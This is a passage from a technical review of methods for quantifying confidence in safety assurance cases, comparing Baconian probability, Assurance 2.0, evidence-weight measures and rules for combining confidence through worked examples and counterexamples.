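Goodenough and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed a different measure. They start from eliminative induction, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620 and that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later formalised. On this view, a claim gains support when people think of ways it could be wrong and rule them out, and further examples of the same favourable result add nothing. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

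If the assessors have identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, the claim has a "Baconian probability" of i/n. A value of 0/n means that they have not yet removed any doubts, whereas an ordinary probability of zero means that the claim is certainly false.

One example is a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that shows up every time the block runs. The developers run one test, which executes blocks 1, 2 and 4 without failing.

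| What the doubt attacks | Reasons for doubt | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | There is an egregious error in block 1, 2, 3 or 4 (one doubt for each) | 3 of 4 |
| The reasoning | Running every block successfully might not rule out egregious errors | 1 of 1 |
| The evidence | The test oracle is wrong; the results are for another version; the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 0 of 3 |
| All | | 4 of 8 |

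The doubt about the reasoning disappears because of how Goodenough and colleagues define an egregious error. Nobody has yet checked the oracle, the version or the record, so those doubts remain. The result is 4/8, meaning that the assessors have identified eight doubts and four are left. Goodenough and colleagues insist that 4/8 is neither 50% nor the same as 1/2.

They compare this with an ordinary probability. Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error. The probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, before any test and 99.9% after the test. This is a small change, while the count of doubts removed about the claim itself goes from 0/4 to 3/4, which they find more informative. A defender of probability could answer that the chance of an error has fallen fourfold, from 0.4% to 0.1%. The probability also reflects how rare such errors are,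 which matters to anyone deciding whether to run the program.

Goodenough and colleagues write that confidence has little or nothing to do with the ordinary probability that a claim is true, so they reject external probabilities in principle. They do allow internal ones. For example, they would write a top claim as "the system is safe with 99.99% probability" and then count the doubts about it.

The main objection is that counting doubts ignores how much each one matters. In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) imagines two doubts about a test report. One is that the engineers tested the wrong version of the software, and the other is that random memory errors in the computer used to write the report changed its contents unnoticed. Eliminating either doubt gives 1/2, although the first is a serious worry and the second is almost absurd.

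Goodenough and colleagues reply that developers would not list trivial doubts merely to raise the score. Graydon answers, using an example from their report, that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubt differently. The four-block program has two paths, and the test followed one of them. An analyst who counts paths gets 1/2, while one who counts blocks gets 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues had already warned against comparing such scores, and they recommend looking at the doubts that remain.

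The count also may not reflect the amount of evidence. If 15,000 successful tests remove a doubt, another 15,000 leave the count unchanged, although they would raise a probability calculated from the tests.

Graydon also argues that Cohen never meant such scores to be added. Cohen put his tests in a fixed order, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed the fourth test had more support than one that passed only the third, but nobody could say how much more. The scores were ranks, like places in a race, but adding 3/4, 1/1 and 0/3 to get 4/8 treats them as amounts. Graydon recommends giving the new measure another name and telling users that nobody has yet established its validity. He leaves open whether it could be useful, so he holds the counts to the same standard as the probabilities.

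He criticizes the score, but assessors can list doubts without scoring them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) explains how assessors can turn each doubt into a small argument that confirms or refutes it, and keep the result for later reviewers. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used Bayesian networks in its assurance cases from 2010 to 2016 and eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company describes the newer approach as "still not quantitative" but thinks it makes a case more honest, because assessors can doubt the argument's structure as well as its evidence. Auditors also accepted the earlier cases, so the certificates do not show which approach was better.

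## The view that numbers serve experiments and not verdicts

Bloomfield and Rushby hold the intermediate view. They use probability theory freely, but in Assurance 2.0 people decide whether a case is good enough by checking the logic of the argument and trying to refute it.

### Logic and challenge before numbers

Assessors check that the argument is valid, which depends mostly on how its pieces connect. The argument must have one top claim, every branch must end in evidence or a stated assumption, and the claim one step establishes must be exactly the claim the next step uses. Software can check these requirements without analyzing what the claims mean.

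Judging whether an argument is sound requires understanding its claims. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims and side-claim of each step to guarantee the step's conclusion, because a step that only suggests its conclusion must contain a gap or an error, which may hide a safety flaw.

Assessors also look for defeaters and try to answer them. They can do this before, during or after the logical check, but they calculate probabilities only for a case that has passed both.

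The standard for passing is called indefeasibility, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) calls a justification indefeasible when people have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby require assessors to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

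The standard does not require certainty. Suppose S can tolerate two failed sensors. No amount of analysis can rule out a third failure. But if the assessors have studied how often sensors fail and have knowingly accepted the risk, a reminder that three might fail would not change their decision. A power cut that nobody had considered could change it, so the case would not meet the standard. Developers can also use the standard to decide when to stop, which is when the remaining doubts could no longer change the decision.

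Assessors judge each accepted doubt by its risk, which is its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could lead to. Small risks can add up. For example, static analysis, in which a program examines the code of S without running it, may produce warnings that people must dismiss by hand, and each dismissal could be a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such doubts might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

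They recommend stating the final verdict in words. Their suggested wording begins with a judgment that the system is adequately safe or unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to tell. The evaluators then explain why they trust this judgment, including which doubts they explored and what evidence could have proved them wrong.

### Weighing evidence

Logic can't settle whether a test campaign is good enough to support a claim. The assessor's confidence in the claim C given the evidence E, written P(C | E), is the obvious measure but an unreliable one, because it can be high even when the evidence is nearly worthless.

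Suppose the assessors of S are already 95% confident that its software has no fault that blocks the shutdown signal, because they trust the team that wrote it. The developers then run a test so easy that nine in ten faulty programs would pass, and the software passes. If fault-free software always passes, Bayes' rule gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.955. The assessors are now more than 95% confident and have a test result to put in the file, but the test raised their confidence by only about half a percentage point.

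Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how far the evidence raises belief in the claim, and how well it separates the claim from its denial. They mostly use two measures. The first comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921, and the second from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War:

Keynes = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Good = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Keynes's measure compares belief in the claim after seeing the evidence with belief before. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Both are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it makes no difference and negative when it counts against the claim.

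In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby translate "neutral" as 0.5 and "confident" as 0.9. An expert who moves from neutral to confident gives a Keynes score of log₁₀(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.26. They call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest trying Good's measure too. By Bayes' rule, Good's score equals the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old. The expert's odds rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the score is log₁₀ 9 ≈ 0.95.

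The table applies both measures to this example and some others. In the card example, which is also theirs, somebody draws a card from a pack, and the evidence is that it is an ace.

| Claim and evidence | Belief before | Belief after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert moves from neutral to confident | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Expert moves from neutral to very confident | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
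| S passes a test that a quarter of faulty programs would pass | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| S passes the easy test | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| The card is the ace of hearts, given that it is an ace | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

"Lukewarm" is a little unfair to the first expert, because anyone who starts at 0.5 can at most double their belief, which limits the Keynes score to log 2, or about 0.30. The evidence about the card scores much higher, even though the card is probably not the ace of hearts. A rule requiring a Keynes score of at least 0.3 would accept the evidence about the card and narrowly reject the evidence that made an expert 99% sure.

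The card example raises another problem. The claim that the card is the ace of hearts has a high score, and it implies that the card is red. But knowing that a card is an ace is no evidence of its colour. Bloomfield and Rushby solve this by requiring support for every part of a compound claim, so there would have to be evidence that the card is a heart as well as an ace.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures can rank evidence differently, but expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. The table suggests that this agreement needs checking, and it supports their advice not to make a numerical score "a rigid criterion" for accepting evidence. They would rather assessors used the ideas behind the measures and considered their prior beliefs and other possible explanations for the evidence.

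Good devised an example that shows why alternative explanations matter. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black, though it seems to support it, because we were ten times more likely to pick a black raven in the second world, where the claim is false. Good's measure gives a score of about −1.

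People can ask the same question without any numbers. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test oracle that was thoroughly checked against the previous version of a system. Confidence in the oracle seems high until somebody asks whether the requirements have changed, and the answer is "yes, a little". Comparing the claim with its denial exposes a gap in the evidence, because the old checks would have gone equally well whether or not the oracle can handle the new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore give those checks no weight. That may be too harsh, since an oracle that handled the old requirements is probably better than an unchecked one.

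### What the experiments are for

In the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby do not advocate assigning numerical probabilities to evidence, but say that "what if" experiments with a range of values "can prove very enlightening". They later recommended such experiments as a way to improve qualitative judgment. An assessor tries different numbers, notices a pattern and uses it when the real numbers are unknown.

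For example, suppose S has passed its tests and the assessors are 94.1% confident that no fault blocks the shutdown signal. The developers can afford either more tests of the same kind or a static analysis. If faulty software that passed the first tests would pass similar ones 95% of the time, another success would raise confidence only to 94.4%. If the static analysis would find nothing wrong with 90% of fault-free programs and 20% of faulty ones, a clean result would raise confidence to 98.6%.

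Nobody has measured these percentages for S, so the assessors try other values. If the analysis is much worse and passes 60% of faulty programs, a clean result still raises confidence to 96%. More tests become the better choice only if they are likely to catch faults that the first tests missed, so they would have to differ from the first tests in some important way.

The pattern also follows from the rules of probability. If E₁ is the evidence already accepted and E₂ is new evidence, then:

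P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises belief. The right side is large when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone, but expected if the claim is also true. More successes in similar tests would not be surprising. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers to look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, and for different kinds of evidence rather than more of the same. Developers can follow this advice without assigning probabilities.

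When pieces of evidence depend on one another in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest experimenting with a Bayesian network to learn how the evidence interacts, and then working out simpler rules for qualitative judgment.

### From 2020 to 2026

In his 2017 lectures, which preceded the manifesto, Rushby made indefeasibility the standard for an argument, but he also expressed the resulting confidence as a probability that the system has no faults. His explanation of why certified aircraft are safe holds only if that probability is about 0.9 or more.

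In their 2022 report, as revised in May 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby included rules for calculating confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence. Assessors could still weigh evidence informally, but the rules required numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby warned that different assessors might start from very different figures, and that the rules were so cautious that they would often give less than the 0.9 that Rushby's explanation requires. They therefore expected people to decide whether a case was good enough by "a holistic human assessment".

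Later in 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the absolute values "carry little significance" and that the calculations were for comparing arguments, or parts of the same argument. One use is deciding how much assurance work to omit for a less critical system. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommended the old rules for general use, because they had developed more precise ones that account for an argument's structure.

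Bloomfield and Rushby published the new rules in a December 2025 report. Logic and challenge are still the main tests in that report, and they repeat this in the abstract of a revision posted in March 2026. In the December report they also work through a Bayesian network for software testing, using probabilities they say they "plucked from the air". They write that the relationships among the values may matter more than the values themselves, and that exploring them can help developers choose their evidence.

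In all these joint works, people judge the argument, and no calculated figure can justify accepting one that they find unsound. The 2020 remarks concerned the weight of individual pieces of evidence, so they do not contradict the later calculations for whole cases.

However, Bloomfield and Rushby now give the numbers more to do. They write that a calculation can raise problems that send assessors back to the logic, so it can indirectly change a verdict. They also suggest using confidence in an estimate of overall risk:

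R = P × R(argument correct) + (1 − P) × R(argument not correct)

Here P is confidence in the argument, and the other terms are the risk if the argument is correct and the risk if it is not. Suppose S would fail on one demand in 10,000 if its argument were correct and on one in 100 otherwise. With 95% confidence, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006, or about one in 1,700. With 99% confidence, it is about one in 5,000. Assessors could use the formula for a what-if experiment, but to estimate the actual risk they must know whether 95% or 99% is right. Estimating the actual risk is a move towards quantification, and the value of P matters as much for it as it does for Bishop and colleagues.

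### Who decides what counts as sound

A critic can object that the verdict only moves the uncertainty into the choice of thresholds. Assessors who call a case sound have decided that the evidence is weighty enough and the remaining risks are small enough. Each decision involves a threshold, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not say where any of them should be. They acknowledge in the 2025 report that people often strike the balance between cost and confidence informally, "if stated at all". Two assessors with the same beliefs could therefore reach opposite verdicts.

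Small doubts can also accumulate without anyone noticing. If an argument rests on 20 independent premises and the assessors are 95% confident in each, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An assessor who considers the premises one at a time might accept them all and call the argument sound. Bloomfield and Rushby tell assessors to consider the combined effect of small doubts, but this advice covers only doubts that somebody has already recognised.

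Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to Graydon and Holloway shows why the missing threshold matters. In the small case for S, Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the completeness of the hazard list to 0.01% and found that another method still gave high confidence in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that nobody could judge such a side-claim to be true, so the case would have failed as unsound. But they go ahead with the calculation when confidence in the list is 85%, so the threshold must be somewhere between 0.01% and 85%.

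They also illustrate a formula by recalculating the AI safety case in which the assessors were only 48% confident that monitoring would detect new cyber attacks. But the assessors thought this subclaim slightly more likely to be false than true, so under Assurance 2.0 the case should not have reached the calculation.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the general objection by saying that soundness was never meant to be certainty. The premises need only be "reasonable or plausible", and the test is whether any remaining doubt could change the decision. How much doubt is tolerable depends on what is at stake, so a single figure would not suit every system. Assessors must also justify each step and record the defeaters they considered, which lets other people find exactly where they disagree in a way that a percentage for the whole case would not.

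Bloomfield and Rushby also concede part of the objection. They say that logical assessment can't distinguish a subclaim that assessors barely accepted from one they were sure of, and that it "does not even provide a way to talk about this". They recommend calculating probabilities after the verdict partly to find such weak points, so that assessors can investigate them further.

This is a good reason to use numbers as a check, but the verdict still has no stated threshold. Recording the reasons for a judgment of soundness makes the judgment easier to criticise, but two competent teams could still disagree about whether the same case passes. Graydon and Holloway's demand for repeatable results therefore applies to these verdicts too.

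## Whether a calculated figure follows the strength of the argument

A calculated confidence is useful, even as a check on a verdict, only if it rises when the argument gets stronger, falls when the argument gets weaker, and stays the same when someone draws the same argument differently. Whether it does so depends largely on the rule that turns confidence in a step's subclaims into confidence in the parent claim they support.

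### The same inputs under different rules

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to the same three subclaims. The assessors' confidence in these subclaims is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, so their doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | The step needs every subclaim, and no two doubts can occur together |
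| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | The step needs every subclaim, and the subclaims are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The step needs every subclaim, and each later figure assumes that the earlier subclaims are true |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | The subclaims cover separate situations of equal weight |
| Highest single value | 0.9 | 0.9 | Any one subclaim is enough, and the strongest covers everything the others cover |
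| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | Any one subclaim is enough, and the doubts are independent |

The sum of doubts, the product and the conditional chain suit a step that needs all its subclaims. Suppose the subclaims are that the engineers have eliminated three different hazards, and S is safe only if all three are gone. The chance that at least one hazard remains is at most 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.45, so confidence in the parent claim is at least 0.55. It is exactly 0.55 only if no two hazards can remain at once. If two could, the sum counts that possibility twice and overstates the doubt. Subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 therefore gives a safe lower limit on confidence, however the doubts are related.

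The product is exact if finding one hazard still present would not change the assessors' confidence about the others. This is seldom realistic when one team worked on all of them. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, confidence that all three hazards are gone rises to 0.8, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. It can't go higher, because it is inconsistent to be more confident in three claims together than in any one of them.

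The conditional chain deals with dependence by using conditional probabilities as inputs. Suppose S must detect overheating, decide to shut down and then insert the control rods. The assessors give 0.9 to detection, 0.89 to the right decision if detection works, and 0.95 to insertion if both earlier stages work. Multiplying these is correct whether or not the stages are independent, because the figures already include any dependence.

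The highest single value and the product of doubts apply when several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Suppose the developers use tests, static analysis and a manual review to show that no fault blocks the shutdown signal. A fault escapes only if all three methods miss it. If they miss faults independently, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003. If the analysis and the review find only faults that the tests would find anyway, confidence stays at 0.9.

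The average, 0.85, is too high for a step that needs all three subclaims, where the maximum is 0.8, and too low for a step where any one of them is enough, where the minimum is 0.9. An average is appropriate when each subclaim covers a separate situation. Suppose the subclaims say that S will work if the coolant overheats during start-up, during normal running and during maintenance. If overheating is equally likely in each, the assessors' confidence that S will work next time is 0.85. If half the risk of overheating comes from start-up, 30% from normal running and 20% from maintenance, the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.865.

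With the same inputs, the doubt about the parent claim depends on the rule and ranges from 0.003 to 0.45, a factor of 150. Choosing the wrong rule can distort the result far more than misjudging an input by a few points.

### Shrinking confidence

Before 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby offered the product and the sum of doubts as general rules for every kind of step. For a single step, the two rules often give similar results. In their 2022 report, they take five subclaims and a side-claim, each with confidence 0.95, and get 0.74 from the product and 0.70 from the sum of doubts. When they lower all six inputs to 0.90, the results are 0.53 and 0.40.

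The difficulty comes when steps rest on other steps. If a step has three subclaims and a side-claim, each with confidence 0.99, the product is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Bloomfield and Rushby then let four such results support another step of the same shape, and so on upwards:

| Levels of argument | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0 |

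They rounded at each level. Without rounding, the product is 0.53 at the third level and 0.08 at the fourth. Either way, the calculation gives almost no confidence at the top of the argument, even though the assessors are 99% sure of everything at the bottom.

Four levels have 4⁴ = 256 items at the bottom, so the product is 0.99²⁵⁶. Removing all the intermediate steps and listing the 256 items under the top claim would give the same result, so a carefully reasoned argument scores no higher than a bare list. Any new item with confidence below 1 also lowers the result, even if the developers added it to strengthen the case.

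The arithmetic is correct. If S needs 256 independent premises and each has a one in 100 chance of being false, two or three are probably false. To be 90% confident in all of them, the assessors would need about 99.96% confidence in each. But S may be safe even if a premise is false. For example, a test record can contain a mistake even though the software has no faults. So 0.07 is the confidence that every premise is true, which is only a lower limit on the confidence that S is safe.

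The calculated figure also depends entirely on the doubts being independent. If all 256 doubts came from a single cause, such as a dishonest contractor who supplied all the evidence, confidence in the whole set would be 0.99. Assessors who know nothing about how the doubts are related can conclude only that this confidence lies between 0 and 0.99.

Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors counteract the shrinkage by multiplying a step's result by a factor of their choice, or by replacing it, for example where a strong theory justifies the step. They kept the optional factor in 2025. Such adjustments can produce more sensible figures, but the figures then partly reflect the assessors' opinion of the argument, which the calculation was supposed to measure.

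### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence explicitly. Each variable, such as whether a claim is true, has arrows pointing to it from the variables it directly depends on, and a table giving its probabilities for every combination of their values.

Suppose one team worked on both hazards of S, and the assessors are 90% confident that the team was competent. They think that a competent team would have eliminated each hazard with probability 0.95, and an incompetent team with probability 0.45. The network has an arrow from the team's competence to each subclaim. Confidence in either subclaim alone is:

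0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

Confidence in both together is:

0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.45² ≈ 0.83

The product rule would give 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, which is nearly the same. But if inspectors then discover that hazard B is still there, confidence in the team's competence falls from 90% to 45% by Bayes' rule, and confidence that the team eliminated hazard A falls from 90% to 67.5%. The product rule assumes that the subclaims are independent, in which case the discovery would leave confidence about hazard A at 90%.

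A claim that depends on three true-or-false variables needs a table of eight probabilities, and one that depends on 20 needs more than a million. Hobbs and Lloyd therefore suggest formulas, called noisy-or and noisy-and, that need one number for each variable and one more for everything else. These formulas fix how the variables interact, so the assessor cannot specify it.

Drawing the network also takes knowledge that the argument doesn't contain. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an argument shows which claims support which, but not whether the same team is responsible for two of them. They criticise a method by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli that generates a network automatically from an argument, because it has the complexity of Bayesian networks without their main advantage. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using simple rules for most steps and building a network by hand where the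 dependencies are complicated.

### Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory has its own rule for combining evidence when assessors leave some belief uncommitted. Graydon and Holloway recalculated an example by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues in which two pieces of evidence bear on the claim that a hazard is sufficiently rare. One is a fault tree analysis, which identifies the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard, and the other is a set of test results.

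| | For the claim | Against it | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

On the fault tree analysis alone, belief in the claim is 0.7 and its plausibility is 0.9, which is everything that does not count against it. Dempster's rule combines the two sources by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other. Three of the products support the claim: both sources for it, or one for it and the other uncommitted. They add up to:

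0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

The sources contradict each other in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19 of the total. The rule discards this part and divides the rest by 0.81 so that it sums to 1, which gives a combined belief of 0.66 / 0.81 ≈ 0.815. Two independent sources that both favor the claim produce more belief together than either does alone, as they do under the product of doubts.

Discarding the contradiction is harder to justify when it is large. Suppose a formal proof gives 0.95 for the software and a failed test gives 0.95 against it, each with 0.05 uncommitted. The two contradict each other in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the total. After the rule discards this, the result is about 0.49 for and 0.49 against. Engineers with this evidence need to find out whether the proof or the test is wrong, but the even split does not show that either must be wrong.

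Graydon and Holloway used this pair of opinions against a method by Lian Duan and colleagues, whose formula gives the same split. They then added a code inspection that found nothing but was fairly weak evidence, and the result then favoured the software. The whole machine was an airport X-ray scanner with a separate timer to limit radiation, and belief in its safety was about 0.9 throughout.

Nešić and colleagues warn that Dempster–Shafer rules for combining evidence can give unrealistic results when users combine many beliefs. A related system, subjective logic, describes an opinion as amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) combines this logic with an explicit measure of how strongly each claim supports the next. Even with full confidence in every input, some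 uncertainty remains in the top claim because the links between claims are uncertain.

Bloomfield and Rushby think these theories are plausible for weighing evidence but unsuitable for the reasoning built on it. In their view, the methods use one calculation to judge soundness, answer objections and measure strength, and do none of these well.

### Altering the examples

Graydon and Holloway reproduced the proposers' small examples where they could, then changed something in them that should affect confidence, or something that should not. They kept the original weights and formulas as far as possible. This made it hard for the proposers to accuse them of misusing the method.

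Later authors have overstated the result, which was counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in both 2022 and 2025 that all the methods can give implausible results, and Nešić and colleagues contrast their own model with all twelve.

Graydon and Holloway could not test the other three. Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues published no reproducible worked example, and Baofeng Guo published a network without its probabilities. Graydon and Holloway could reproduce part of Hobbs and Lloyd's example, but did not understand its claims well enough to invent a fair variation. They also noticed that Guiochet and colleagues' rule for a step that needs all its premises gives no result unless belief in every premise is exactly 0 or 1.

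**A weak subclaim among strong ones.** Ayoub and colleagues' method averages the beliefs about each hazard to get the belief that the engineers have dealt with all of them. Graydon and Holloway extended the example to 21 hazards, each with a belief of about 0.8, and obtained 0.801 overall. They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the software that proved one hazard absent, so the proof did not show what it was meant to. Belief about that hazard dropped from 0.8 to 0.05, but the overall figure fell only to 0.765.

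A drop of 0.75 in one of 21 equal parts lowers the average by only 0.75 / 21, or about 0.036. But one uncontrolled hazard can kill somebody, however well the engineers have dealt with the other 20.

Six methods could hide missing or contrary evidence in ways like these. One, by Fuping Zeng and colleagues, still gave "very high" confidence in the top claim when confidence that the software met one of its four safety requirements was very low. Graydon and Holloway applied Denney, Pai and Habli's method to a hypothetical case in which an aircraft's airspeed probe had failed more often than the argument allowed, and confidence fell from "high" to "medium".

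Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite fault, because one of its rules multiplies beliefs. When assessors had at least "high" confidence about each of 20 hazards, the method produced "very low" confidence in safety. It produced the same result when they were certain about 19 hazards and had almost no evidence about the other.

Engineers have some freedom in deciding what counts as one hazard. They might list "a sensor fails" once, or list each sensor separately. This choice should not affect confidence if the system and the evidence stay the same.

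Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple example of the problem. A step has two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. If somebody replaces the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, the average becomes (10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%. The average rises even though confidence in the weaker subclaim is still 50%, because that subclaim is now one of eleven being averaged instead of one of two.

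In one example, Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one. They report that belief fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but they seem to have divided by 21 when only three hazards were left. Dividing by three gives about 0.555. The corrected figure no longer supports their claim that the method would reject the argument, but belief still falls by more than a quarter for no good reason.

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues' network for the small case about S combines 90% confidence that the engineers have eliminated hazards A and B with 85% confidence that the hazard list is complete. The result is 89.460% confidence that S is safe. Graydon and Holloway found that this rose to 89.996% when they raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, and was still 86.404% when they lowered it to 0.1%, which Bloomfield and Rushby misquote as 0.01%.

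The cause is a table inside the network, whose values Zhao and colleagues themselves called "very arbitrary". According to the table, an incomplete list spoils the argument only if the missing information was obtainable, and then only 20% of the time. The published results imply a 20% chance that it was obtainable. Even if the list is certainly incomplete, the probability that it spoils the argument is therefore only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and confidence cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864. Graydon and Holloway's list of inputs puts the chance that the information was obtainable at 85% instead of 20%. Confidence would then fall to about 75%, which is still high for someone who has no faith in the list.

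Some counterexamples applied to only one method. One question in Sunil Nair and colleagues' questionnaire is whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled a hazard log, so a long record of incompetence would count as a "yes". The SERENE project's network had separate variables for how often failures occur and how severe they are, but it did not record whether the severe failures were the frequent ones. It therefore gave identical results for two systems, although one was about a million times riskier.

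### The reply of 2025

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer relies on checking soundness before any calculation and on choosing a rule that fits the kind of step. They conclude that their method is "not susceptible" to the counterexamples, and repeat this in the abstract of the March 2026 revision. Barrett and colleagues had already chosen Assurance 2.0 for their study of AI safety cases, partly because it is claimed to address Graydon and Holloway's concerns.

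The soundness check removes the extreme cases. Nobody would accept a proof with the wrong premises as evidence that a hazard is absent, so assessors would reject the argument before the calculation. But Bloomfield and Rushby admit that most methods, including their new one, are not very sensitive to a single weak subclaim among many, so all the protection comes from the check.

Suppose a step has 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 60%, and the assessors barely accepted that last one as true. The average is 93.25%, only 1.75 percentage points lower than if all 20 were at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating confidence should reveal such weak subclaims. The average would not reveal this one, although anyone reading the 20 figures would notice it at once. The product is more helpful, because it falls from 36% to 23%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the product and the sum of doubts as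 additional warnings, though no longer as the main calculation.

They dismiss the example of the split subclaim as contrived, arguing that if developers divided one test campaign into ten, each small campaign would justify less confidence than the whole, so the average would not rise so much. This is true when developers divide the evidence and each part supports the same claim as before, but not when they divide the claim. Anyone who is 95% confident that the engineers have eliminated all ten hazards must be at least 95% confident about each one. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence about each hazard would have to fall to about 75%, which is inconsistent with being 95% confident about all ten together.

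Weights solve the problem better. If the original two subclaims each carried half the weight, the ten new ones should share one half between them. The weighted average is then 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%, however many new subclaims there are. Bloomfield and Rushby's method permits such weights, which they say should reflect risk. Graydon and Holloway found that every published example of an argument over hazards used equal weights.

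### Matching the rule to the step

Choosing the right rule is harder than it seems because it depends on the exact wording of the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the weighted average with a step that covers hazard 1, hazard 2 and all other cases, including both hazards together. These account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in their subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%, and including a side-claim held with 99% confidence reduces it to 89.6%.

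If the parent claim is that S will cope with the next dangerous event, this is correct. If the claim is that the engineers have dealt with every hazard, confidence in it cannot be more than 80%, because it implies that they have dealt with the other cases, and confidence in that is only 80%. An assessor who gives 89.6% to the whole and 80% to a part of it has made the same kind of mistake as one who is more confident in a strict failure limit than in a loose one. This mistake is easy to make in Assurance 2.0, where the logical check requires all the subclaims of every such step to hold, but the calculation may then average them.

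Another example in the 2025 report has this difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby average 97% confidence that the software passed its tests, 99% that the specification is correct and 92% that the test oracle is correct, and get 96% confidence that the software is correct. But these are not separate situations, because a wrong oracle undermines the meaning of the tests whenever they run. Multiplying the three figures would give about 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the average ignores these dependencies and that a Bayesian network would represent them better.

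### What happens when a side-claim fails

Under the new method, assessors multiply the confidence from the subclaims by the confidence in the side-claim. If confidence in the hazard list is 0.1%, this gives 0.09% confidence that S is safe, though the soundness check would have stopped the calculation. The calculated figure now depends strongly on confidence in the hazard list, as Graydon and Holloway wanted.

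However, S might be safe even if the list is incomplete, since the missing hazards might be minor or might never arise. The full calculation, which follows from the rules of probability, is:

confidence in the parent = s × u + (1 − s) × v

Here s is confidence in the side-claim, u is confidence in the parent claim if the side-claim is true, and v is confidence in the parent claim if the side-claim is false. Multiplication amounts to setting v to zero. Zhao and colleagues' network amounts to setting it to 0.864. The formula that uses 0.5 for complete ignorance lies in between. With u at 0.9, the three choices give:

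| Value of v | List 99.9% trusted | List 85% trusted | List 0.1% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 76.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.864 | 90.0% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

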